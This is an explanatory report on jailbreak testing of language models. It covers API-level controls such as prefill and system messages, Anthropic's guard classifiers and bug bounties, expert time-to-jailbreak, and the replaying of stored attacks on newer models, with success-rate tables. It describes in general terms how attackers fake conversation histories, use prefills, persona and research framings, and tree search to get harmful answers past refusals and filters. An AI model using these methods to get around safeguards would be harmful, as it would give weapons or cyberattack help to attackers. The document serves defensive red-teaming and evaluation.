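Removing special tokens is the simplest of these controls, but Zhu and colleagues found that it protects less than expected, because models can react to some ordinary text much as they do to special tokens.

Chatbot users can't write the system message, but developers who use the API, the interface for programs, usually can. Anthropic's main API also lets developers supply earlier turns for both the user and the assistant, according to its reference page, *Create a Message*. An attacker with this access can invent a history in which the model has already complied.

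Anthropic loosened one of these limits on 28 May 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.8 and began letting developers add system messages partway through a conversation (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). This helps when instructions change during a long task, but it also gives API customers another place to put text that the model may treat as authoritative, so testers should attack this position too.

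Anthropic extended prefill to requests that use tools in January 2025, but has since dropped it from newer models. Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not support it, and Fable 5 has returned an error for it since its release on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same error for the models released in November. Older models still accept prefills, including Opus 4.5, which will stay available until 22 January 2027.

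Anthropic didn't explain in the release notes why it withdrew prefill, so the change may not have been a response to jailbreaks. It had already ruled out prefill with extended thinking, a longer reasoning stage, in an older guide, *Prefill Claude's response*. Customers can't turn off the reasoning stage on Fable 5, so prefill may no longer suit the way these models work. Whatever the reason, a tester who re-runs a stored prefill and gets an error learns that the interface blocks it, but not whether the model would resist it if it got through. DeepSeek's interface still accepted a prefill when Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

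Anthropic's ban on prefills has one narrow exception. If a filter stops an answer partway, the customer can ask another model to continue from the partial text, even if that model normally rejects prefills. The text must match what the first model wrote, so an attacker can't choose it freely.

Anthropic's newest limit restricts edits to earlier turns. Its API returns the model's reasoning as encrypted blocks, which customers send back with each new request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reject a request if the customer has changed the system message, tools or conversation that came before a block. The rule also applies to four other models, but only for accounts created since 31 August 2026.

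Anthropic introduced the rule to stop other companies from training models on Claude's reasoning, and any protection against jailbreaks is a side effect. Customers can also drop the affected blocks, after which the edited request goes through. The encryption may matter more against format attacks, because it keeps customers from writing the reasoning stage, where Struppek and colleagues placed many of their prefills on open-weight models. But people can still imitate the style of that reasoning in a user message, as Ye and colleagues did.

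### How guard classifiers recognise harmful content

Interface limits don't block a persona or a fake form in an ordinary user message. To block those, a provider needs a filter that recognises the harmful content itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic built from two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer.

Anthropic trained both classifiers from a constitution, here meaning a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In chemistry, for example, the list permits explanations of high-school material and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model with no refusal training wrote requests and answers for each entry. The researchers added versions of these examples that were translated, reworded or placed inside known jailbreaks, so the classifiers learned from the same content in many formats.

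After each token t, the output classifier estimates the probability pₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. The service stops the answer once this estimate exceeds a threshold τ, so an answer of n tokens gets through in full only if

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ τ

This classifier does not receive the prompt. If it were meant to block pancake recipes, it would treat a recipe the same way whether an attacker had used a ship's cook persona, a recipe card or a prefill to get it. One output filter can therefore cover many format attacks, including some not yet invented, as long as the answer remains recognisable.

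### The first round of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to test a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws). About 183 of them actively took part. They were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

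An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much harmful detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports had successful answers to all ten questions, although nine had them for more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had successful answers to more than five. Only four reports had a successful answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had one to the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

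Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than the classifiers. They made the questions sound innocent, or produced very long answers that gained points through volume. None of the successful attempts used an established universal jailbreak that keeps the request openly harmful.

One reported jailbreak at first looked like a complete success, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The error was in the service around the classifier, which is a good reason for testers to attack the deployed service as well as its parts.

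Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the red-teamers' queries against different combinations of safeguards. The success rate was about 16% on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions. Even so, nearly all the protection on these prompts came from the classifiers.

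The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then built a version for chemical weapons with a longer list of permitted content, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. It reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks, including kinds absent from the training data, from 86% to less than 5%. It also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The bounty participants never attacked this version, so its results don't show that it resists human attackers as well as the prototype did.

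### The next four systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that continued red-teaming exposed two weaknesses in the two-classifier design. The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could miss an answer whose harmful meaning was clear only alongside the prompt. The input classifier could miss a request whose meaning became clear only once the model began to answer.

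These attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, a relative drop (or "jailbreak tax") of about 56% and 34%. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer, as the model writes it, together with the prompt. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so the third system screened everything with a small classifier and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The fourth replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on internal states the model has already produced.

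Participants tried to get all four systems to answer eight weapons-related questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
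| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings come from how seldom the larger classifier runs. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges reaches the second stage, the average cost is

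c₁ + e · c₂

In the third system, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and e was about 10%, so the total was roughly 0.43c₂. The probe uses almost no compute and forwarded only 5.5% of exchanges, so the fourth system uses about 0.055c₂, an eighth as much as the third. This is in line with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

For the exchanges it passes on, the probe also contributes to the final decision:

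z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. On stored jailbreaks, it also did better than a combination of two ordinary classifiers.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than the improvement in cost. If the fourth system had been only as robust as the first, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but testers who build on their earlier attempts make the count even less predictable.

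Anthropic also changed the rules from the third system onward. It gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, replaced four of the eight questions, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped or motivated participants, which makes the low rates more impressive. But queries also no longer used up participants' credits. If that led them to send more queries per idea, the number of vulnerabilities per attempt would have fallen even with the same classifiers.

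The time it took to find vulnerabilities shows no steady trend either. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours each. One attack achieved this against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Serious vulnerabilities in the third system took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the fourth took 30 hours, out of about 1,736 hours of testing in total.

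No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. However, skilled attackers have defeated guard classifiers, including the third system. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore weaker evidence that a vulnerability is closed than the number of attempts suggests.

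The probe has to run inside the service that hosts the model, so only the model's operator can use it. On the leaderboard from Timm and colleagues, two models with strong safeguards yielded no universal jailbreaks. They recommend screening inputs, reasoning and outputs, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Cunningham and colleagues compare the fourth system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. This comparison overstates the progress, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The newest system also refused slightly more than the two before it. All these figures are shares of ordinary traffic, some of which may have been harmful, so they are not exact rates of wrongful refusal.

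Some users can also have a much higher refusal rate than the average over all traffic. In the 2025 study, the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The filter may block a toxicologist every day without ever affecting most customers.

Newer deployments cover subjects beyond weapons. Fable 5 has run classifiers on requests and answers since its release, with separate refusal categories that include cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Amazon's guide to using the model on AWS, warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and advises customers to treat refusals as a normal outcome. Amazon gives no percentage and doesn't separate the classifiers' refusals from the model's.

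In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals in biology and two other categories because it had measured few false positives there. It did not resume charging for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output, which suggests that the filter blocks harmless requests more often in that field.

Customers can also have a refused request sent automatically to another model. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic permits Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 as the substitute. A tester who turns this on has to record which model answered, because a harmful response might come from the substitute after the original filter had blocked the request.

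### Rapid response and later bounties

Retraining a classifier takes less effort than retraining the model it protects, so a provider can update it whenever a new attack appears. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed collecting a handful of prompts that use the new attack, having a language model generate many similar ones, and fine-tuning the classifier on the enlarged set. In its tests, this substantially reduced the success of both the observed attacks and unseen variants, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The generated examples were important for blocking the unseen variants.

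The method depends on someone noticing the first examples. A jailbreak shared on social media soon gives the provider material to train on, but one used privately and rarely may not. A filter trained this way should block a stored copy of the attack, so a tester learns more from trying a new variant.

Bounties can give providers examples of jailbreaks before attackers make them public. In Anthropic's first bounty, participants could earn the reward with answers only half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve them. Later rounds corrected this by paying more for attacks that got answers to more of the questions and adding a bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail.

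Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular testing by people even when automated tests are available, because a developer that relies on a fixed set of synthetic attacks may end up with a filter that blocks only those attacks well. They also report that, during development, they found further software errors that worked as jailbreaks. Any update to the service can reintroduce such errors, so a vulnerability that a provider has closed may reopen even if the model and classifier haven't changed.

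### How long experts need

Another way to compare successive safeguards is to measure how long a skilled team takes to break them. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023 and published its first public analysis of the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

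In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute reports that jailbreaking took 10 minutes on one model and seven hours on another about six months newer, a 42-fold increase. Protection varied by subject, with experts needing about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. A developer could therefore report the longer time while leaving most subjects almost as exposed as before.

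Davies also compared the models' resistance with their capability benchmark scores and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Developers therefore can't expect a more capable model to be harder to jailbreak without further work on its safeguards.

Expert time is an easy measure to understand, but it depends on who the experts are and which methods they already know. A team that has already broken one model will probably try the same methods first on its successor. If those work, the time may be only minutes. If they fail, the hours measure the search for a new method. A single pair of times also shows little about how much the result would vary between teams. Seven hours is a real obstacle for a casual user, but not for a determined group, especially if it can reuse the jailbreak on every question or pass it on to others.

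### Disclosure and downloaded copies

A developer can fix only the vulnerabilities it knows about, which it may learn of from its own tests, a bounty, invited outside researchers, or a public post. Private reports give a hosted provider time to respond before attackers can use the details. The newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (FAR.AI, 2025) describes how FAR.AI's researchers tested GPT-5 before release and got past all of the model's real-time safeguards. OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before releasing the model. FAR.AI held back further information until after a disclosure period, so outsiders could not check the fix at the time.

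Every control in this section runs in the software around the model, so it doesn't protect downloaded copies or other companies' services that run the same weights. If a developer says it has fixed an open-weight model with a filter, the fix therefore applies only to the service that uses the filter.

Researchers who find an attack on a hosted model can publish it with little risk to that service once the provider has installed a fix. If the model has been downloaded, the attack keeps working on existing copies however long they wait. The developer can still use a private report to improve its next release, and researchers can publish success rates and the general mechanism without the text of the attack. Anyone who deploys the weights can then add a suitable filter, but an attacker running a private copy has no reason to add one.

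## Re-running old attacks on newer models

The simplest way to check whether a developer has fixed a vulnerability is to send the stored attacks to the new version unchanged. If the requests, settings and judge also stay the same, the tester can compare the results directly with those of the first round. Results have varied widely between developers. Some jailbreaks from 2025 still work on almost every request to a later model, while others have stopped working entirely.

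### An old jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The clearest case of a vulnerability that persisted comes from a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that Struppek and colleagues published in May 2026. The model refused every direct request about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but each of the three attacks they tried succeeded on at least 98% of requests in every domain.

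| Attack | Access needed | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 that imitates a developer's test mode | User's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Invented user identity with special authorisation | User's message and system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill that imitates a safety assessment | User's message, system message and start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

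The old jailbreak needed the least access and time, and it worked at least as well as the other two. Under these methods, the jailbroken model also kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards failed to address a publicly known jailbreak. They do not report how often it worked on V3.2, so the replay shows that the vulnerability remains but not whether it has become easier or harder to exploit.

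NIST, the US standards agency, found a similar problem in an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528. The model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. NIST considered R1-0528 the most secure DeepSeek model it had tested.

Other tests make DeepSeek's progress look better. In the FlagEval series described earlier, jailbreak prompts succeeded much less often on DeepSeek's later models. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) ran four established attacks on V4-Pro, and none succeeded more than 10% of the time according to any of three judges. Their new attack succeeded 86% to 90% of the time.

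These results are compatible because the average success rate of a collection of attacks can fall far while the best attack still works nearly every time. A tester who had stored only the four established attacks would have reported that V4-Pro was fairly robust. The verdict can therefore depend as much on which attacks were stored as on the model.

### One template on 23 models

In September 2025, an independent researcher building tools to detect misbehaviour by AI agents noticed that a prompt written to generate realistic test data could be turned into a jailbreak. Making a reusable template that worked reliably on one model took two or three hours, and confirming that it worked unchanged on three of four leading models took about three days. The template combines well-known kinds of role framing and document format. The researcher has not published its text.

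The researcher later ran the template on 23 models from seven providers, using the 179 requests in ClearHarm. The researcher tested most models twice, once with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and once with it set high. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each response on how specific and convincing it was, and only a perfect score counted as a success.

| Model | Success rate, reasoning off or minimal | Success rate, reasoning high |
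|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% each | 0% each |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
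| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |

The template worked on every request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on none of the requests to the three later Claude models. DeepSeek's models hardly changed. With reasoning turned off, V3.2 gave full help on 176 requests and V4 Pro on 178, a difference that could easily be chance. These results agree with the replay of the test-mode jailbreak, even though the two attacks came from different people.

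Google's models improved from one generation to the next, but Gemini 3.1 Pro without reasoning still complied with 26 of the 29 cyber requests (90%). It complied with 35 of the other 150 (about 23%), so its overall rate of 34.1% understates how vulnerable it remained to cyber requests.

For Kimi K3, the improvement depended partly on the reasoning setting. With reasoning on, the model never complied, and it explicitly labeled the prompt a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning texts. With reasoning off, it complied with 20.1% of the requests. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights can turn reasoning off, so that rate is more relevant to them. It covers only this template, not prefills, to which the later Kimi K3.1 Pro was still highly vulnerable.

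Reasoning slightly raised the attack's success rate on both Gemini 2.5 models. Summaries of their reasoning suggested that the template had already worked by the time they began to reason, and they used the extra text to plan more detailed answers. A tester who replays an attack at only one reasoning level could therefore miss the more vulnerable setting, which isn't always the lower one.

### The same model at a later date

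When the researcher first tried the template, between September and November 2025, Grok 4 was among the models it jailbroke most reliably. In the later test, the template worked on only 11.2% of requests to Grok 4. The model's name had not changed, so its developer may have added safeguards to the existing service. A biological-risk flag often appeared in the model's visible reasoning just before it refused a biology request, which also suggests a deliberate change. But the first trials were informal, so the size of the drop is unclear.

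The template did even worse on the newer Grok 4.5. It never succeeded without reasoning, and it produced only one partly complete answer with reasoning. Yet in July 2026 Timm and colleagues combined other known techniques into universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in every domain except biology. Grok 4.5 would have looked almost completely secure to a tester whose only stored attack was the template.

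Some low rates came from filters. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had complied with 99.4% of the requests, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gave only one response that the judge counted as a success, and it was probably a false positive. Muse Spark's interface returned nothing for 114 of the 179 requests when the model ran without reasoning, and nothing for all 179 when it ran with reasoning. The run with reasoning therefore gives almost no information about what the model would do without the filter. The other run gives a little more, because 65 requests got a response and the model gave no clear help on any of them.

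The three newer Claude models all scored zero, but perhaps for different reasons. About half the requests to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 got an empty response, which suggests a filter blocked them. Haiku 4.5 never returned an empty response, so its refusals probably came from the model itself. They could also have come from a filter that replies with a short refusal message, which an outside tester would find hard to distinguish from the model's own refusal.

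The researcher also began sharing the template with developers in September 2025. Some fixed the vulnerability, while others released new models without addressing it. The test therefore measures how models respond to an attack that some of their developers had already received.

### Which parts of the template mattered

To find out why the template worked, the researcher tested versions that each lacked one of its six components. Removing the most important component lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still complied with 47% of requests. A different component mattered most for Gemini 3 Pro. Five of the six were important for at least one model, and the sixth made almost no difference for any of them.

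This has a consequence for replays. Suppose a template for getting pancake recipes has three components, each of which does its job 97% of the time, and the template works only if all three do (the numbers are invented). Its success rate is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 91%

If the developer trains the model to resist one component, so that it works only 10% of the time, the rate falls to

0.10 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 9%

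Two of the three components work as well as before, even though the replay suggests that the developer has fixed nearly everything. An attacker who replaces the blocked component could restore most of the original success rate. Testers who know which component mattered on the old model can check for this by replaying the components separately as well as together.

In this experiment, removing a component of the prompt also shortened it, which may have affected the results. The researcher tested models only without reasoning and did not repeat the experiment on the most recent models, so the results don't show which change made those models resist the attack.

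### One template, one judge, one run

The main test used a single version of the template. The researcher tried a few variants informally but did not run them on the full set of requests, so a score of zero applies only to that version, not to the whole class of attacks.

The researcher had a coding agent check the judge's successes for responses that began with a refusal, and about 1% looked doubtful. But even a few errors can matter when successes are rare. All five of Gemini 3.5 Flash's successes with reasoning began with a refusal, and three were short, so its true rate could be lower than 2.8%. The strict threshold lowers the measured rates, because it counts a response with substantial but incomplete help as a failure. An expert biologist who reviewed some of the Gemini and Grok responses found extensive, usable detail in them, although some instructions were incomplete or scientifically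 flawed.

Running each request once gives a reasonable estimate of the average success rate. Kimi K3's 36 successes in 179 attempts have a 95% Wilson interval of about 15% to 27%. A single run is much less reliable for individual requests. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) collected ten answers to each of its jailbreak prompts, and nearly one in five prompts received both the lowest and the highest possible score. A stored prompt can therefore work once in the first round and fail once in the second even if the model has not changed.

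### Eleven attacks on twelve models

Testing many attacks makes the results depend less on the quirks of any one prompt. Huang and colleagues, who developed the JailMeter judge, applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the prompts on 12 models, four from the Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. The methods included DAN, nested fiction, and requests written as computer code. They found that success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single family.

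Some of this fall may come from how the prompts were made. Methods that needed a target or helper model used two older ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini. A method that adjusts its wording to the target's replies will have produced prompts suited to those two. Those prompts may fail when sent unchanged to a newer model, even if the same method would succeed after adjusting to it. This is much less of a problem for fixed formats such as DAN.

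Model size also complicated the trend. As in the earlier tests of complicated formats, smaller models sometimes resisted attacks only because they could not follow the instructions. An attack that failed on the old model may therefore work on a more capable successor, so the failures from the first round are worth replaying as well as the successes.

Several methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported. Some of them soften a request by rewording it or splitting it up. The JailMeter judge counts answers to the milder version as failures, but earlier judges often counted them as successes, so comparing these results with the published rates would exaggerate how much newer models have improved.

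### Three successive Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found the fixed formats even less effective against newer models. The study also tested one-off persuasion, described earlier, and tree search, which both generate new text for each request. In tree search, an attacker model writes several candidate prompts, keeps the ones that get the most promising replies, and builds on them for up to three steps.

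| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One-off persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust on the two attacks run on all three models. Replaying only the fixed templates would have made Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 look almost immune, but tree search got harmful answers to 5% to 9% of the same requests. The study did not run the fixed templates on Fable 5.1, so it does not show whether that model had become vulnerable to some of them again.

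The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks in the table, because the attacker model changed between rounds and the order depends on the rule for combining the five judges' verdicts. If one or two judges were enough to confirm a jailbreak, Opus 4.8 would have been the least robust. Under stricter rules, Fable 5.1 was the least robust. Fable 5 was the most robust under all the rules.

Fable 5's advantage in the tree search also came largely from not responding. It responded to 56.1% of the prompts from the two attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among tree-search attempts that got a response, success rates were similar, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. For persuasion, the models' success rates still differed clearly when counting only attempts that got a response.

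The three models were weak on different subjects. Under the two attacks, requests to develop exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Requests for misinformation succeeded 21.7% of the time on Fable 5, the highest rate of the three models, and requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1. A tester who saved only the attacks that worked on Opus 4.8 would have had many examples about exploits and might have missed the subjects on which the Fable models were weakest.

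### A research-framing attack after disclosure

He and Li re-tested an attack after telling developers about it. The attack presents harmful requests as part of AI safety research. In May 2026, they ran two versions of it on models including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's coding model, and they later ran the same two on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with two judges, and 80 from HarmBench, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge.

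| Version of the attack | Requests and judge | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | AdvBench, GPT-4 | 86% | 38% |
| Stronger | AdvBench, Llama Guard | 86% | 36% |
| Stronger | HarmBench, own classifier | 73% | 41.3% |
| Weaker | AdvBench, GPT-4 | 34% | 8% |
| Weaker | AdvBench, Llama Guard | 52% | 50% |
| Weaker | HarmBench, own classifier | 26% | 25.0% |

The stronger version lost about half its effectiveness, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. According to the GPT-4 judge, it succeeded 43 times in 50 on the older model (95% interval about 74% to 93%) and 19 times in 50 on the newer one (about 26% to 52%). All three measures also fell. The newer model is still vulnerable, since the attack works on more than a third of the requests.

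For the weaker version, the conclusion depends on the judge. GPT-4's verdicts suggest that OpenAI had nearly fixed it, while the other two measures barely changed. The two AdvBench judges assessed the same 50 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, but one counted 4 successes and the other 25. Someone would have to read those answers to tell which judge was more accurate.

It is also unclear whether the disclosure caused the improvement. The two models have different purposes and are several releases apart, and OpenAI could have made GPT-5.6 Sol more resistant without using He and Li's report. The success rate of PAIR, an older attack by other researchers, also fell from 30% to 3.8% on HarmBench, which suggests that at least part of the improvement was not specific to what He and Li reported.

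Two of the other attacks in the comparison fill the prompt with hundreds of examples of harmful answers. Both scored 0% on HarmBench requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts before the model could respond, so the result does not measure the model's refusal training.

Their results are compatible with those in Timm and colleagues' *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack and the testers estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,000. An attack that works 36% to 41% of the time falls well short of the leaderboard's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, but it would still be useful to an attacker. The leaderboard also used different requests, limited to severe harms for which providers often have special filters.

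He and Li also tested two successive versions of Gemini, both in ordinary conversation and through the interface that lets a model call software tools. In conversation, the stronger version of the attack succeeded 80% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 20% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judged by GPT-4. Through the tool interface, the rate rose from 70% to 80%. Replaying the attack only in conversation would have shown a large improvement that did not extend to the tool interface, so the record of every stored attack should include the interface as well as the text.

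### What a failed replay can mean

A stored attack can fail on a new version for several reasons, only one of which is that the developer has fixed the underlying weakness.

An old attack may fail on a newer model because the developer has taught the model or a filter to recognise the attack's text. OpenAI's suspected safeguard against old role-play prompts on GPT-3.5 seems to have worked this way, since typos could largely defeat it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* expects this to become more common as developers train models to resist jailbreaks, because a model can learn to refuse any prompt with the features of a known jailbreak. The benchmark may in future test such refusals separately from refusals of the harmful request itself.

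Recognising the text of one attack gives little protection if attackers can easily produce others. He and Li gave a coding agent a written description of their attack, and it built five separate working versions for about $3 each. A block on the original wording might not have stopped any of them. On three commercial models, the new versions succeeded 72% to 75% of the time on average, compared with 68% to 92% for the original.

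An old attack can also fail on a newer model because retraining changes how a model responds to many individual prompts, including ones its developer never considered. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even among identically trained models, only 4.7% of 3,212 prompts worked at least nine times in ten on every model.

A rough calculation shows how little one failure can establish. Suppose that before the replay a tester believes there is a 30% chance that the developer fixed the underlying weakness, a 30% chance that it only taught the model to recognise the text, and a 40% chance that it did neither. Suppose also that the replay would fail 95% of the time in each of the first two cases and 30% of the time in the third, simply because the model is different. (All these numbers are invented.) The overall chance of a failure is

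0.30 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69

A failed replay raises the probability of a real fix by only 11 percentage points, to about 41% (0.285 / 0.69). Recognition of the text is an equally likely explanation.

Replaying many different attacks on a newer model makes it less likely that they all failed by chance. But if the developer had access to all of them, the model may have learned to recognize those specific attacks, so testers should withhold some variants from the developer in the first round.

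## Testing whether a vulnerability is closed or has moved

When a stored attack fails on a new model, the cause may be ordinary variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires training the same kind of model several times and checking which jailbreaks work on each copy. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026) reports such an experiment.

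### The same training, repeated

The researchers started with 75 base models of one billion parameters each, three for each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of pretraining text with its own filtering and mixing. The three models for each recipe differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its data. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model 20 times and recorded how often the model did not refuse.

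This gave a list of 3,212 rates for each model, and the researchers correlated the lists of every pair. With only 20 answers per prompt, chance keeps even two identical models from correlating perfectly, so they used a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ · ρ₂)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two lists. To find a model's reliability, the researchers correlated the rates from its odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers, then adjusted the result upward because each half contains only ten answers. For one typical pair, the measured correlation was 0.933 and the reliabilities were about 0.947, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.985.

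The table also gives the carry-over, the share of prompts reliable on one model that are also reliable on the other. A prompt counts as reliable if it works at least nine times in ten. The last column shows, for 91 attack templates, how often a template that leads another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model trails it on the second.

| Relation between the two models | Corrected correlation | Carry-over | Leads reversed |
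|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Same data, different run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Different data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the change in which templates work best comes with a new pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The same template was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Reusing the seed hardly helps. When the researchers repeated one run twice with its original seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with each other and with the original model, because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic grow during training.

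A developer that builds a new version on a new base model changes much more than the seed. If its models vary like these, about four in ten prompts that worked reliably on the old version would stop doing so even if nobody had worked on jailbreaks. The failure of one old prompt on a new base model is therefore weak evidence of a fix.

A collapse across many prompts is stronger evidence. In the study, most prompts that were reliable on one model but not on another trained on the same data still worked fairly often on the second. The study's figures imply that only about one in 200 of the prompts reliable on the first model worked at most 10% of the time on the second. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on the other. If 50 stored prompts fall from near-certain success to almost none, chance differences between pretraining runs are an unlikely explanation.

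The developer may still have trained only on prompts that resemble the stored ones. In another experiment, the researchers kept three base models but replaced the safety examples in their fine-tuning data. The corrected correlation between models with the old and the new safety data was 0.558, lower than between different pretraining runs. It was 0.821 on prompts built from well-known jailbreak templates and 0.390 on prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak, probably because only the old safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak. Which prompts work can therefore depend heavily on which attacks the developer trained against.

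A tester who wants stored prompts to keep working should look for ones that work on several models. Only 4.7% of the prompts were reliable on all twelve models trained from one data recipe, and about 0.4% were reliable on all 150 models.

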